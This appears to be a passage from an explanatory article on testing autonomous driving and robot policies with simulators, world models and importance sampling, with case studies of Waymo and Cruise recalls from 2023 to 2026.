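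The team compared RoboART's predictions with more than 500 real trials under twelve conditions. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's real success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. RoboART had predicted that the table height would reduce success much more than the person would. Its predictions differed from the real success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of that gap is due to chance, since a rate based on 20 trials has a standard error of up to 11 points. The team then recorded about an hour of extra demonstrations under each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success rates. Retraining on these demonstrations raised the success rates under those conditions by a factor of two to seven.

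Most of the remaining error probably comes from treating "abnormal" as "will fail". When the team used real photographs of the changed conditions instead of edited ones, the average errors were no smaller, at 20 and 21 points, though it had fewer photographs. RoboART also can't detect changes that a camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object. Its main limit for safety is that it only predicts whether the robot will complete the task, so finding that a person near the table hardly affects grasping does not establish that the arm will avoid the person. The Veo study's edited scenes are better suited to checking this, because the policy acted in them and a viewer could see what it did.

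None of these searches gives a failure rate for real use. To estimate one from a result such as "10% success at this table height", a developer would also need to know how many customers have a table of that height.

### Weighting failures by how likely they are

*Importance sampling* lets engineers make dangerous cases common in a test and still calculate the real failure rate. Let P(x) be the probability of test case x in real operation and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

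failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/q is the weight. A case that the test makes 500 times too common gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the policy crashes in 1% of those cases. The real crash rate is then one in 100,000 encounters. Engineers run 10,000 tests and make the car ahead brake hard in half of them.

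| | Car ahead brakes hard | Car ahead brakes gently |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters, P | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of tests, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, P/q | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Tests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 50 | 0 |
| Crashes × weight | 0.1 | 0 |

The raw crash rate is 50 in 10,000, which is 500 times too high. The weighted estimate is 0.1 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, the correct rate. Its relative error is about 14%, and plain sampling would need five million runs to match that precision.

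The method is less reliable for failures that the engineers did not expect. Suppose the policy also crashes in one of every 100,000 encounters with gentle braking. The real crash rate is then twice as high, but about 95% of the time, 5,000 tests with gentle braking will contain no such crash and the engineers will report half the true rate. If one of those tests ends in a crash, its weight of 1.998 multiplies the estimate by 21. The estimates from many repetitions of the experiment would average to the true rate, but nearly every one of them would be wrong.

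### Feng and colleagues' test traffic

The same *Nature* paper is the landmark application of importance sampling to automated driving. Feng and colleagues started with a traffic simulator built from recordings of ordinary driving. On a two-lane highway, their policy crashed in about one of every six million 400-metre tests. Plain sampling needed 190 million tests to measure that rate to within 30%. In traffic trained to be dangerous, an average of 91,000 tests was enough, about 2,100 times fewer. The raw crash rate in this traffic was about 20,000 times the natural rate, and importance weights corrected the estimate for the difference.

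In their traffic, only the most dangerous nearby vehicle departs from normal behaviour, and only at selected moments, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If the test doubled the probability of the chosen action at each of 30 steps, the weight would be about one in a billion, and a few unusual runs would determine the estimate. The network that controls the traffic loses reward whenever a crash has a large weight, so it learns to keep the estimate stable.

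The team also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on two test tracks with virtual vehicles around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million for plain sampling. However, so few tests would very probably miss any kind of crash that the dangerous traffic doesn't make more common.

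Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with the estimate from their simulator of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the simulated ones do, both estimates will be too low. The method also varied only the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, not other conditions such as weather.

Several members of the team have since made the method part of a proposed independent safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed scenarios, similar to a human driving test, with a weighted crash-rate estimate in dangerous traffic. The tester needs no access to the policy's internals. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that the ordinary traffic simulator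 produces realistic crash rates and crash types. The earlier version also blends dangerous behaviour with ordinary behaviour when choosing what the key vehicle does. This limits how much unexpected behaviour can distort the estimate, because if ordinary behaviour keeps a 10% share of the choice at each step, no single step can have a weight above 10.

Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search limited to such conditions and behaviour would therefore miss most crashes.

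### Why a generated elephant has no rate

Feng and colleagues could calculate their weights because they had a numerical model of how often drivers brake or change lanes. When an engineer prompts a world model with "an elephant crosses the road", nobody has a value for P, the probability of that event in real traffic. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, states that "prompting fixes which failures appear but not their frequencies."

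Suppose the policy hits 30 of 1,000 generated elephants. That 3% estimates only the probability of a collision once an elephant has appeared, and it may be too low if the network generates mostly easy cases, such as elephants in daylight.

Engineers sometimes need only an upper limit on how often a rare event occurs. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles in a city without meeting an elephant, engineers can be 95% confident that it meets fewer than one per 33 million miles. Even if a policy hit every elephant, the added crashes would then equal less than 1% of the injury-crash rate of human drivers in Waymo's cities. For events that fleets do meet, such as a tyre lying in the lane, engineers can take the frequency from road records.

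Engineers could also use a world model to estimate how likely a rare event is. They could generate thousands of continuations of an ordinary scene and count how often the car ahead brakes hard. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *DriveOddsBench* whether such counts match reality. They gave 11 video models up to two seconds of real video from each of 200 driving scenes and had each model generate 16 continuations. They then measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead in the generated videos and in the real video.

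Each scene has only one real continuation, so the true odds of each outcome are unknown. But if a model's odds are right, the real value is equally likely to hold any rank among the 17 values (16 generated and one real). It should therefore fall outside the range of the generated values in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. It did so in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one example, which the team chose to show the problem, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 generated futures.

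Sixteen continuations are too few to directly test a one-in-a-million probability. But if they often leave out what really happened within a few seconds, the model is unlikely to get much rarer events right.

Video models can misrepresent the odds of even simple physical events. *CaliBench* (2026) compared generated videos of dice, roulette and other games of chance with the known odds. Most models favoured a few outcomes, and Google's Veo 3.1 always produced the same result on dice. *PAWBench* (2026) found that words in a prompt with no bearing on the physical odds still changed how often outcomes appeared. Rewording a prompt could therefore change a policy's measured failure rate even if the policy and the road stayed the same.

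### Recovering probabilities from generative models

Engineers can calculate the probability of what some generative models produce. A language model writes text one small piece at a time and assigns each piece a probability, so multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used this to estimate how often a language model produces a very rare output. They changed the model's internal settings until the output became common, sampled from the changed model, and weighted each sample by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the changed one. They tested the method on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion, and had independent estimates of each probability for comparison.

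A world model that builds video from discrete pieces could allow the same calculation, but the result would be the probability of a crash in the model's generated video, which could differ from the probability on real roads. If a model had learned from its training videos that cars always brake in time, the calculation would give a very precise estimate that was too low.

A safer approach keeps the probabilities outside the image generator. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a car approaches an intersection with slightly wrong sensor readings, and a generative network learns to produce errors that may lead to a collision. The researchers chose the normal distribution that the errors follow, so they can calculate how likely any set of errors is. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) estimates collision rates with a *normalizing flow*, a generative network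 that provides the probability of each sample it produces.

Hybrid simulators, which combine a traffic model with a video network, are well suited to estimating how often rare failures occur. In a system like AlpaSim with OmniDreams, engineers could use a traffic model with measured frequencies to decide when the car ahead brakes. They could then make hard braking more common and store a weight for each run to correct for the change. The video network would only render the result, so the estimate would not rely on it for traffic probabilities. The estimate would still depend on whether the generated images affect the policy as real ones do.

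### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

If engineers don't trust a simulator's failure rate, they can correct it with real trials. Suppose a robot succeeds in 32 of 50 real trials, or 64%. The engineers recreate those 50 trials in the simulator, where it succeeds in 39, or 78%. They then simulate 10,000 more trials of the same kind and get 80%. The simulator evidently makes the task too easy, but it also indicates that the 50 chosen trials were slightly harder than average, by two percentage points. Adding those two points to the real result gives 66%. As a formula,

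estimate = R̄ + β (S̄_all − S̄_paired),

where R̄ is the real success rate, S̄_paired the simulated rate on the same trials and S̄_all the rate on the additional ones. The example uses β = 1. Statisticians call the simulated result a *control variate*, and choose β to make the estimate as precise as possible. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the same correction when the cheap results are a model's predictions. A constant error in the simulator does no harm, because it cancels out.

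The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the best such estimate from n real trials, each with a simulated twin, and k extra simulated ones:

variance = (σ² / n) × [1 − ρ² k / (k + n)],

where σ² is the variance of the real results and ρ is the correlation between a real trial and its twin. With unlimited simulation, k / (k + n) approaches 1, so n real trials are worth n / (1 − ρ²). The last column of the table shows how often the two results must agree if the policy succeeds in 80% of both real and simulated trials.

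| Correlation between paired trials | 50 real trials are worth | Paired trials that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 98 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 263 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 2,513 | 99.7% |

A simulator that gives the right answer in 84% of trials adds the equivalent of only 17 real trials, no matter how many simulated runs it performs.

### Trial by trial, not policy by policy

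The correlations of 0.98 and above from robot world models can't go into this formula because they compare the average success rates of several policies. *Persistent Robot World Models*, for example, averages five real and eleven simulated rollouts for each task and policy before it calculates a correlation across three policies. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of trials and another in 40%, both in reality and in the simulator. The correlation across policies is perfect. But when the better policy fails a trial in the simulator, it may be no more likely than usual to fail the same trial on the real robot. The correlation between that policy's paired trials is then zero, and the simulator does not raise its effective number of real trials above the 50 actually run.

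Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured the correlation between paired trials on a real robot arm and in a physics simulator. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from one photograph. For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation was 0.72, and combining 60 paired trials with 700 simulated ones reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. The variance formula predicts a reduction of nearly half. Part of the difference arises because the team calculated intervals that remain valid for small samples and did not adjust β.

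For another policy, π₀, the correlation was 0.59 when the object could start in any of four positions. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulation saved nothing. The simulator had predicted that one position was harder than the others, but not which attempts from the easier positions would fail. Even a perfect simulator could not reach a correlation of 1, because a real robot may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same start. The researchers reduced this problem by simulating 20 slightly different starting points for each real one and averaging the results. They leave measuring the correlation between paired trials for video world models to future work.

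Luo and colleagues, who mostly work at NVIDIA, report much higher values for driving. They replayed 138 real drives through intersections in a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets, using the same policy. The smallest distance to another vehicle in the real drives had a correlation of 0.995 with the distance in the simulated ones. Adding 781 more simulated drives made the 138 real drives as informative as 807 real drives alone. This is a favourable case, because the simulated car probably stayed near the recorded path and the other vehicles were largely in their recorded positions. For a walking robot, the correlation between the real and simulated error in its speed was only 0.07, and 200 real trials combined with simulation were still only about as informative as 200 real trials alone.

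Both teams worked with averages, and Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not capture rare, dangerous outcomes. Even at a correlation of 0.9, 50 real trials without a failure would count as about 263 trials, enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 1%. If the real rate is one in a million, 50 paired trials will almost certainly contain no real failure, so engineers can't tell from them whether the simulator reproduces such failures. For rare failures, the correlation is roughly the share of real failures that also occur in the paired simulation, assuming the two rates are equal. Engineers need a collection of real failures to measure that share.

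The intervals also need checking. When Badithela and colleagues tested control variates using a second simulator in place of the real world, adding simulated trials could make the intervals narrower but less reliable. An engineer who looked only at the width would think the estimate was improving.

### Events with probability zero

Search can only find events that the simulator can produce, and importance sampling can only reweight them. Neither method can reveal an event that has zero probability in the simulator, such as a crash that a world model always turns into a near miss. Real trials could reveal the event, but only if it happens in one of them.

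*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) warns that a world model trained on drives that nearly all ended safely may be unable to generate collisions at all. The paper presents a world model intended to show safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either, and tests driving decisions based on it with a real van and staged pedestrian crossings. Training a model this way can restore collisions between familiar road users, but it can't add a kind of road user or behaviour that is missing from the data.

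More simulation makes it harder to notice that a simulator leaves out some events. Suppose engineers use simulation to estimate that a policy fails in one of every ten million scenes, with a relative error of 10%. If an event that the simulator can't produce occurs in one of every million real scenes, and the policy fails in half of those scenes, the real failure rate is six in ten million. Further runs will narrow the interval around an estimate that is one sixth of the real rate.

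Engineers can at least compare the failure rate they measured in the simulator with the risk from new kinds of scenes. If Good-Turing estimation gives a 1.2% chance that the next real scene is of a new kind, and the policy fails in only one of every 10,000 such scenes, those failures alone occur in 1.2 of every million real scenes. That is twelve times the simulator rate.

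## What did the robotaxi failures of 2025 and 2026 reveal about missed events?

When Waymo announced its world model in February 2026, it said its driving software covers billions of miles in virtual worlds and masters complex scenarios there before it meets them on public roads. By the end of November, one of its cars had driven into a flood, others had entered coned-off freeway lanes, and another had crashed after setting off from a junction where a police officer had told it to wait. Waymo has to report safety defects to NHTSA in recall filings that anyone can read, so outsiders can study these failures in unusual detail. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the car may drive, and rarely takes the car off the road.

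The failures have six kinds of cause, and some cases have more than one.

| Cause | Case | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene missing from the tests | Possibly the police traffic break | A scenario written from ordinary police practice |
| Scene present in the wrong version | Flooded 40 mph road; some freeway closures | The same scene at other speeds, with other layouts and traffic |
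| Hazard seen but ranked wrongly | School buses; some freeway closures | Old and new software compared on the same encounters |
| Physical quantity not visible | Depth of the flood water | Real water of known depth |
| Human signals and authority | Officer at a junction; traffic break | An officer whom passing traffic hides for a few seconds |
| Many vehicles or outside infrastructure failing together | San Francisco power cut | A whole fleet sharing a limited number of remote assistants |

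### What the filings leave out

There is no public record of which tests Waymo ran before these events, or of how far it trained its policy in generated worlds. A fault may have reached the road because no test contained the scene, because the car handled the scene in simulation, or because engineers knew about the fault but had not yet fixed it. The last explanation applies at least partly to the May 2025 recall of 1,212 cars, which followed at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, Waymo had identified the problem through its internal safety processes and was already updating its software before NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024. Waymo doesn't say whether it learned of the problem from simulation or from the crashes.

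Thin barriers would be hard for a video world model to reproduce. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, a chain one centimetre thick is less than a pixel thick at 20 metres, so a network could easily leave it out. Testing with a real chain across a track would be cheaper and more reliable than generating one.

Outsiders also see only the faults that reach the road. If ten dangerous faults do, simulation may have caught 990 out of 1,000 or ten out of 20. The public record would look the same in both cases, because filings don't include the crashes that simulation helped to prevent.

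A car can also crash in a situation that its developers anticipated. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. A child in the road is a standard test scene, so the car may have hit the child because it couldn't brake in time, not because the tests left out such an event. NHTSA has asked Waymo what caused the crash and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

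### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, the company describes "an area of improvement regarding untraversable flooded lanes specific to higher-speed roadways."

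Two months earlier, Waymo had published its generated video of a flooded cul-de-sac. That scene would have counted as covered on a test list with an entry for "flooded street", but it differs from the San Antonio road in several ways that affect what a car should do.

A car on the faster road has to decide much earlier whether to stop. By the EU's braking figures for belted passengers, it needs about 31 metres to stop from 40 mph and about five from 15 mph, and a wet road lengthens both distances. A camera two metres above the ground sees water 31 metres away at less than four degrees to the surface, compared with about 20 degrees for water five metres away. At the shallower angle, the water mostly reflects the sky, so the camera gets little information about the road underneath.

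Stopping is also riskier on the faster road, because another car may be close behind. A car there should slow down and drive through a shallow puddle. In a cul-de-sac, a car can stop with little risk, so a policy that gives too much weight to keeping up with traffic could pass every test in one and still drive into the San Antonio flood. The filing doesn't explain why the car kept going, but it limits the defect to higher-speed roads and describes cars that "may slow but not stop." This suggests that the mistake was in the decision, since the car had detected the water.

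Engineers could have written the event as a logical scenario with three parameters: a water depth of 2 to 60 cm, an approach speed of 20 to 45 mph, and the distance to the car behind. Ten values of each would make 1,000 concrete scenarios. The car would pass if it stopped before the edge of any water deeper than a set limit. A generated world could run this test without simulating how cars float, because the result is known by the time the car reaches the water. Engineers might not need images either. The filing's wording suggests that the software has an explicit signal for untraversable water, which they could feed to the software that makes driving decisions in a conventional simulator.

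However, muddy water 10 centimetres deep can look the same on camera as water 60 centimetres deep unless a kerb, another car's wheels or a floating chair shows the depth. The furniture in Waymo's cul-de-sac made that flood easier to judge than an empty sheet of water on a main road. To find out how often the software mistakes deep water for shallow, engineers would have to drive up to real water of known depth.

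Waymo's first remedy, applied on the day of the incident, used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with an elevated flood risk. It didn't change the decision itself. NHTSA replied that the company still had to describe a final remedy in an amended report. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Those streets may have been slower than the roads in the recall, so the pause doesn't prove that the remedy failed on the roads it covered. It does show that avoiding floods by forecast and map works only if someone knows where the water will collect.

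### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software has features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. If the software calculated that a waiting car was blocking one, the car could set off again while children were still getting on or off.

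Those features had existed for some time, but this behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking a priority vehicle in situations where the car should have stayed where it was. A test of the predictions alone could have shown an improvement, because the fault lay in how the rest of the software used them.

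Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a school bus on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of a car passing a school bus in Atlanta that day. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo also said in its filing that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, and that the safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally. In December, the company recalled 3,067 cars.

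The obvious test is to replay the same encounters with school buses on the old and new software releases, and investigate every case where the vehicle starts moving only under the new one. Lee's form of adaptive stress testing, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, would automate the search.

However, the replay must continue until the bus has finished, because a test that ends once the car has stopped would record a pass. NHTSA asked Waymo about four situations: a bus preparing to load passengers, loading them, finishing, or having its stop arm out. Each could become a scenario with its own pass criterion. A stop can easily last longer than the 20-second rollouts in the OmniDreams comparison, and a pure video model would have to keep the arm extended and the children in place throughout.

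It is still unclear whether the update solved the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed at least five violations after Waymo had assured it of a fix. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company would keep analysing its cars' performance and make the necessary fixes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations came after the update was deployed. The update removed one reason the cars set off too early, but there may be others.

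### Why the construction-zone fix did not hold

Waymo tried several times in 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. The spring entries below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn entries come from press accounts of the later filing.

| Date | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
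| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Narrowed the cars' operating conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, suspended all freeway rides and recalled 4,488 cars |

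Some of these dates differ between reports. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June according to the filing, but in July according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. According to the recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), three cars were in a closed lane on 9 November. There may have been two groups of three, or the DMV and Waymo may have dated the same event differently.

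The April measures probably failed because they addressed a different fault. The Phoenix closures were planned, so better advance information could help the cars avoid them. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones that closed the adjacent lane. According to the filing, the software may have prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

These reasons call for different tests. Engineers can detect a failure to recognise a zone by showing the software many layouts of cones and signs. If the software recognises the zone but treats another hazard as more urgent, the test also has to contain that hazard. A car might cope with either a slow lorry ahead or cones to its left, but drive through a gap in the cones when it meets both. Pairwise testing is designed to find such combinations, but it needs both "lane closure" and "hazard in own lane"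 to be on the engineers' list.

The June update addressed both reasons. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available. The autumn incidents could still have happened for several reasons.

One possible explanation is that the engineers defined the problem too narrowly. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the eight cars misjudged lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The June filing concerned "construction zones", while the November one concerns closed freeway lanes in general. A row of cones and a parked patrol car can close the same lane but look different, so an update tested mainly on cones might not recognise the patrol car. This would not explain why the three cars on 9 November drove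 into a zone that had cones.

More driving could also explain part of it. Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August and added freeways in Austin in September. The spring filing describes 13 incidents in 38 days, and the autumn reports describe 11 in 40 days. If the cars were driving three times as many freeway miles by then, the rate per mile would have fallen by almost three quarters. Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell. A partial improvement might not have satisfied the DMV, since people work in these lanes.

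The engineers may also have had fewer distinct examples than incidents. The 13 spring incidents took place on three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars with identical software that pass the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, the shared-fault problem that Koopman and his co-authors described. Engineers would learn little more about other layouts from seven cars at one closure than from a single car.

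Engineers need to test an update at about 300 different closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than 1% of closures. Waymo hasn't said how many it tested before it returned to the freeways. Generated worlds suit this job because engineers can use layout control to vary the cone spacing, light, traffic and positions of work vehicles. But the layouts would have to come from highway agencies' records and from closures that the engineers hadn't used to develop the update, because 300 variations on one night in the Bay Area would mainly confirm that the software could now handle that night.

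Passengers and officials judged the failures more harshly than one would from the crash record alone. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his Waymo sped up in a construction zone in May, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. On 11 November, after incidents recurred despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective action, the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo pointed to the absence of injuries and collisions, and said its service continued safely on surface streets. The DMV will lift the ban only when the company shows that its corrections work.

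### Police officers and traffic breaks

In a *traffic break*, a California Highway Patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it, often so that others can clear debris or a crash ahead. Rivers describes a Waymo car in San Francisco that tried to get past a traffic break on 6 November, briefly using the shoulder before the police blocked it. No sign or lane marking indicates that drivers should stay behind the patrol car. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because he could tell from the police car's swerving that he shouldn't pass.

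This is the most likely example of a scene that was missing from the tests, although Waymo hasn't said so. Police use the manoeuvre routinely, so an engineer could have learned about it from a patrol officer and written it as a scenario in an afternoon. In the scenario, the patrol car weaves at 30 mph, the other cars slow down, and the policy fails if it overtakes the patrol car or leaves the lanes. The surrounding traffic has to behave realistically, because if the simulated drivers overtake the patrol car, a policy that does the same will look normal.

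The second November recall of 4,488 cars followed a crash at a junction on 8 May. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that the car set off once the junction looked clear and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle. A crash report to NHTSA, probably about the same event, gives the location as Austin and the Waymo car's speed as 8 mph, and lists no injuries. Waymo found that its software didn't keep applying the officer's order to stop while the officer was out of view. The company knows of no other collision with this cause, and it updated the cars between mid-September and 6 November.

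Engineers could test for this by having the officer give the same order every time and varying how long a passing lorry blocks the view, from half a second to ten seconds. The policy passes if it stays at the line until the officer waves it on. A hybrid simulator can run this test reliably because it records where the officer is even when no camera sees him. In a pure video model, such as XPeng's, he may not reappear after the lorry passes. Setting off may then be the right decision in the generated world, and the policy would pass the test for the same behaviour that caused the crash.

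### When many cars fail together

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets, and some blocked one another. Waymo explained on 23 December that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may occasionally request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. In a published analysis, Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society explained how these requests can exceed the assistants' capacity. It added that the order of the answers matters too, because one car may have to move before the next can.

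The assistants could quickly fall behind. In an invented example, 500 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and request confirmation one time in ten, which produces 25 requests a minute. If each answer takes a minute, a team of 20 can answer only 20 requests a minute, so the backlog at first grows by five a minute. Each car waiting for an answer is stationary and may block others. With only ten cars at dark junctions, the same team would be idle most of the time.

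A car tested alone would pass in both situations, since asking for help is a cautious response. The fault appears only when the cars share a city and a pool of assistants. Engineers can find it without photorealistic images. A simple traffic simulation in which every light in a district goes dark would show how many assistants the fleet needs, but it also has to include blocked junctions, slow mobile networks and emergency vehicles. A live drill would show how fast the assistants answer.

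Remote help can be too slow even for a single car. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Clearing the road quickly depended on whether someone at the scene could take over the car, which a test of the driving policy doesn't measure.

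### Other operators and robots

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a more serious failure in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the kind of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars. Many driving tests count a collision and move on to the next scene, so they don't show what the car does afterwards.

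The Cruise car and the Waymo cars at the school buses and the Austin junction all responded correctly at first and then did the wrong thing. The San Antonio car also began sensibly by slowing down. Developers could look for this pattern by running every test for another minute after the first correct response, with the hazard still present. Drift makes these longer tests harder in a pure video model than in a conventional simulator.

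Tesla's record is harder to interpret. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using Tesla's driving software. A person supervises that software in customers' cars, so a report may reflect a lapse by the driver as well as a fault in the policy.

Manipulation robots have no comparable public recall filings, but they could have some of the same faults. If a person tells a robot arm to wait and then reaches across the table, the arm may hide the person's hand from the camera. The robot should keep waiting until the person gives a new instruction. A video world model could delete the hand once it is hidden, and a robot that resumed work too early would then appear safe. To test this, engineers would need a simulator that tracks the hand throughout, or a real arm and an artificial hand.
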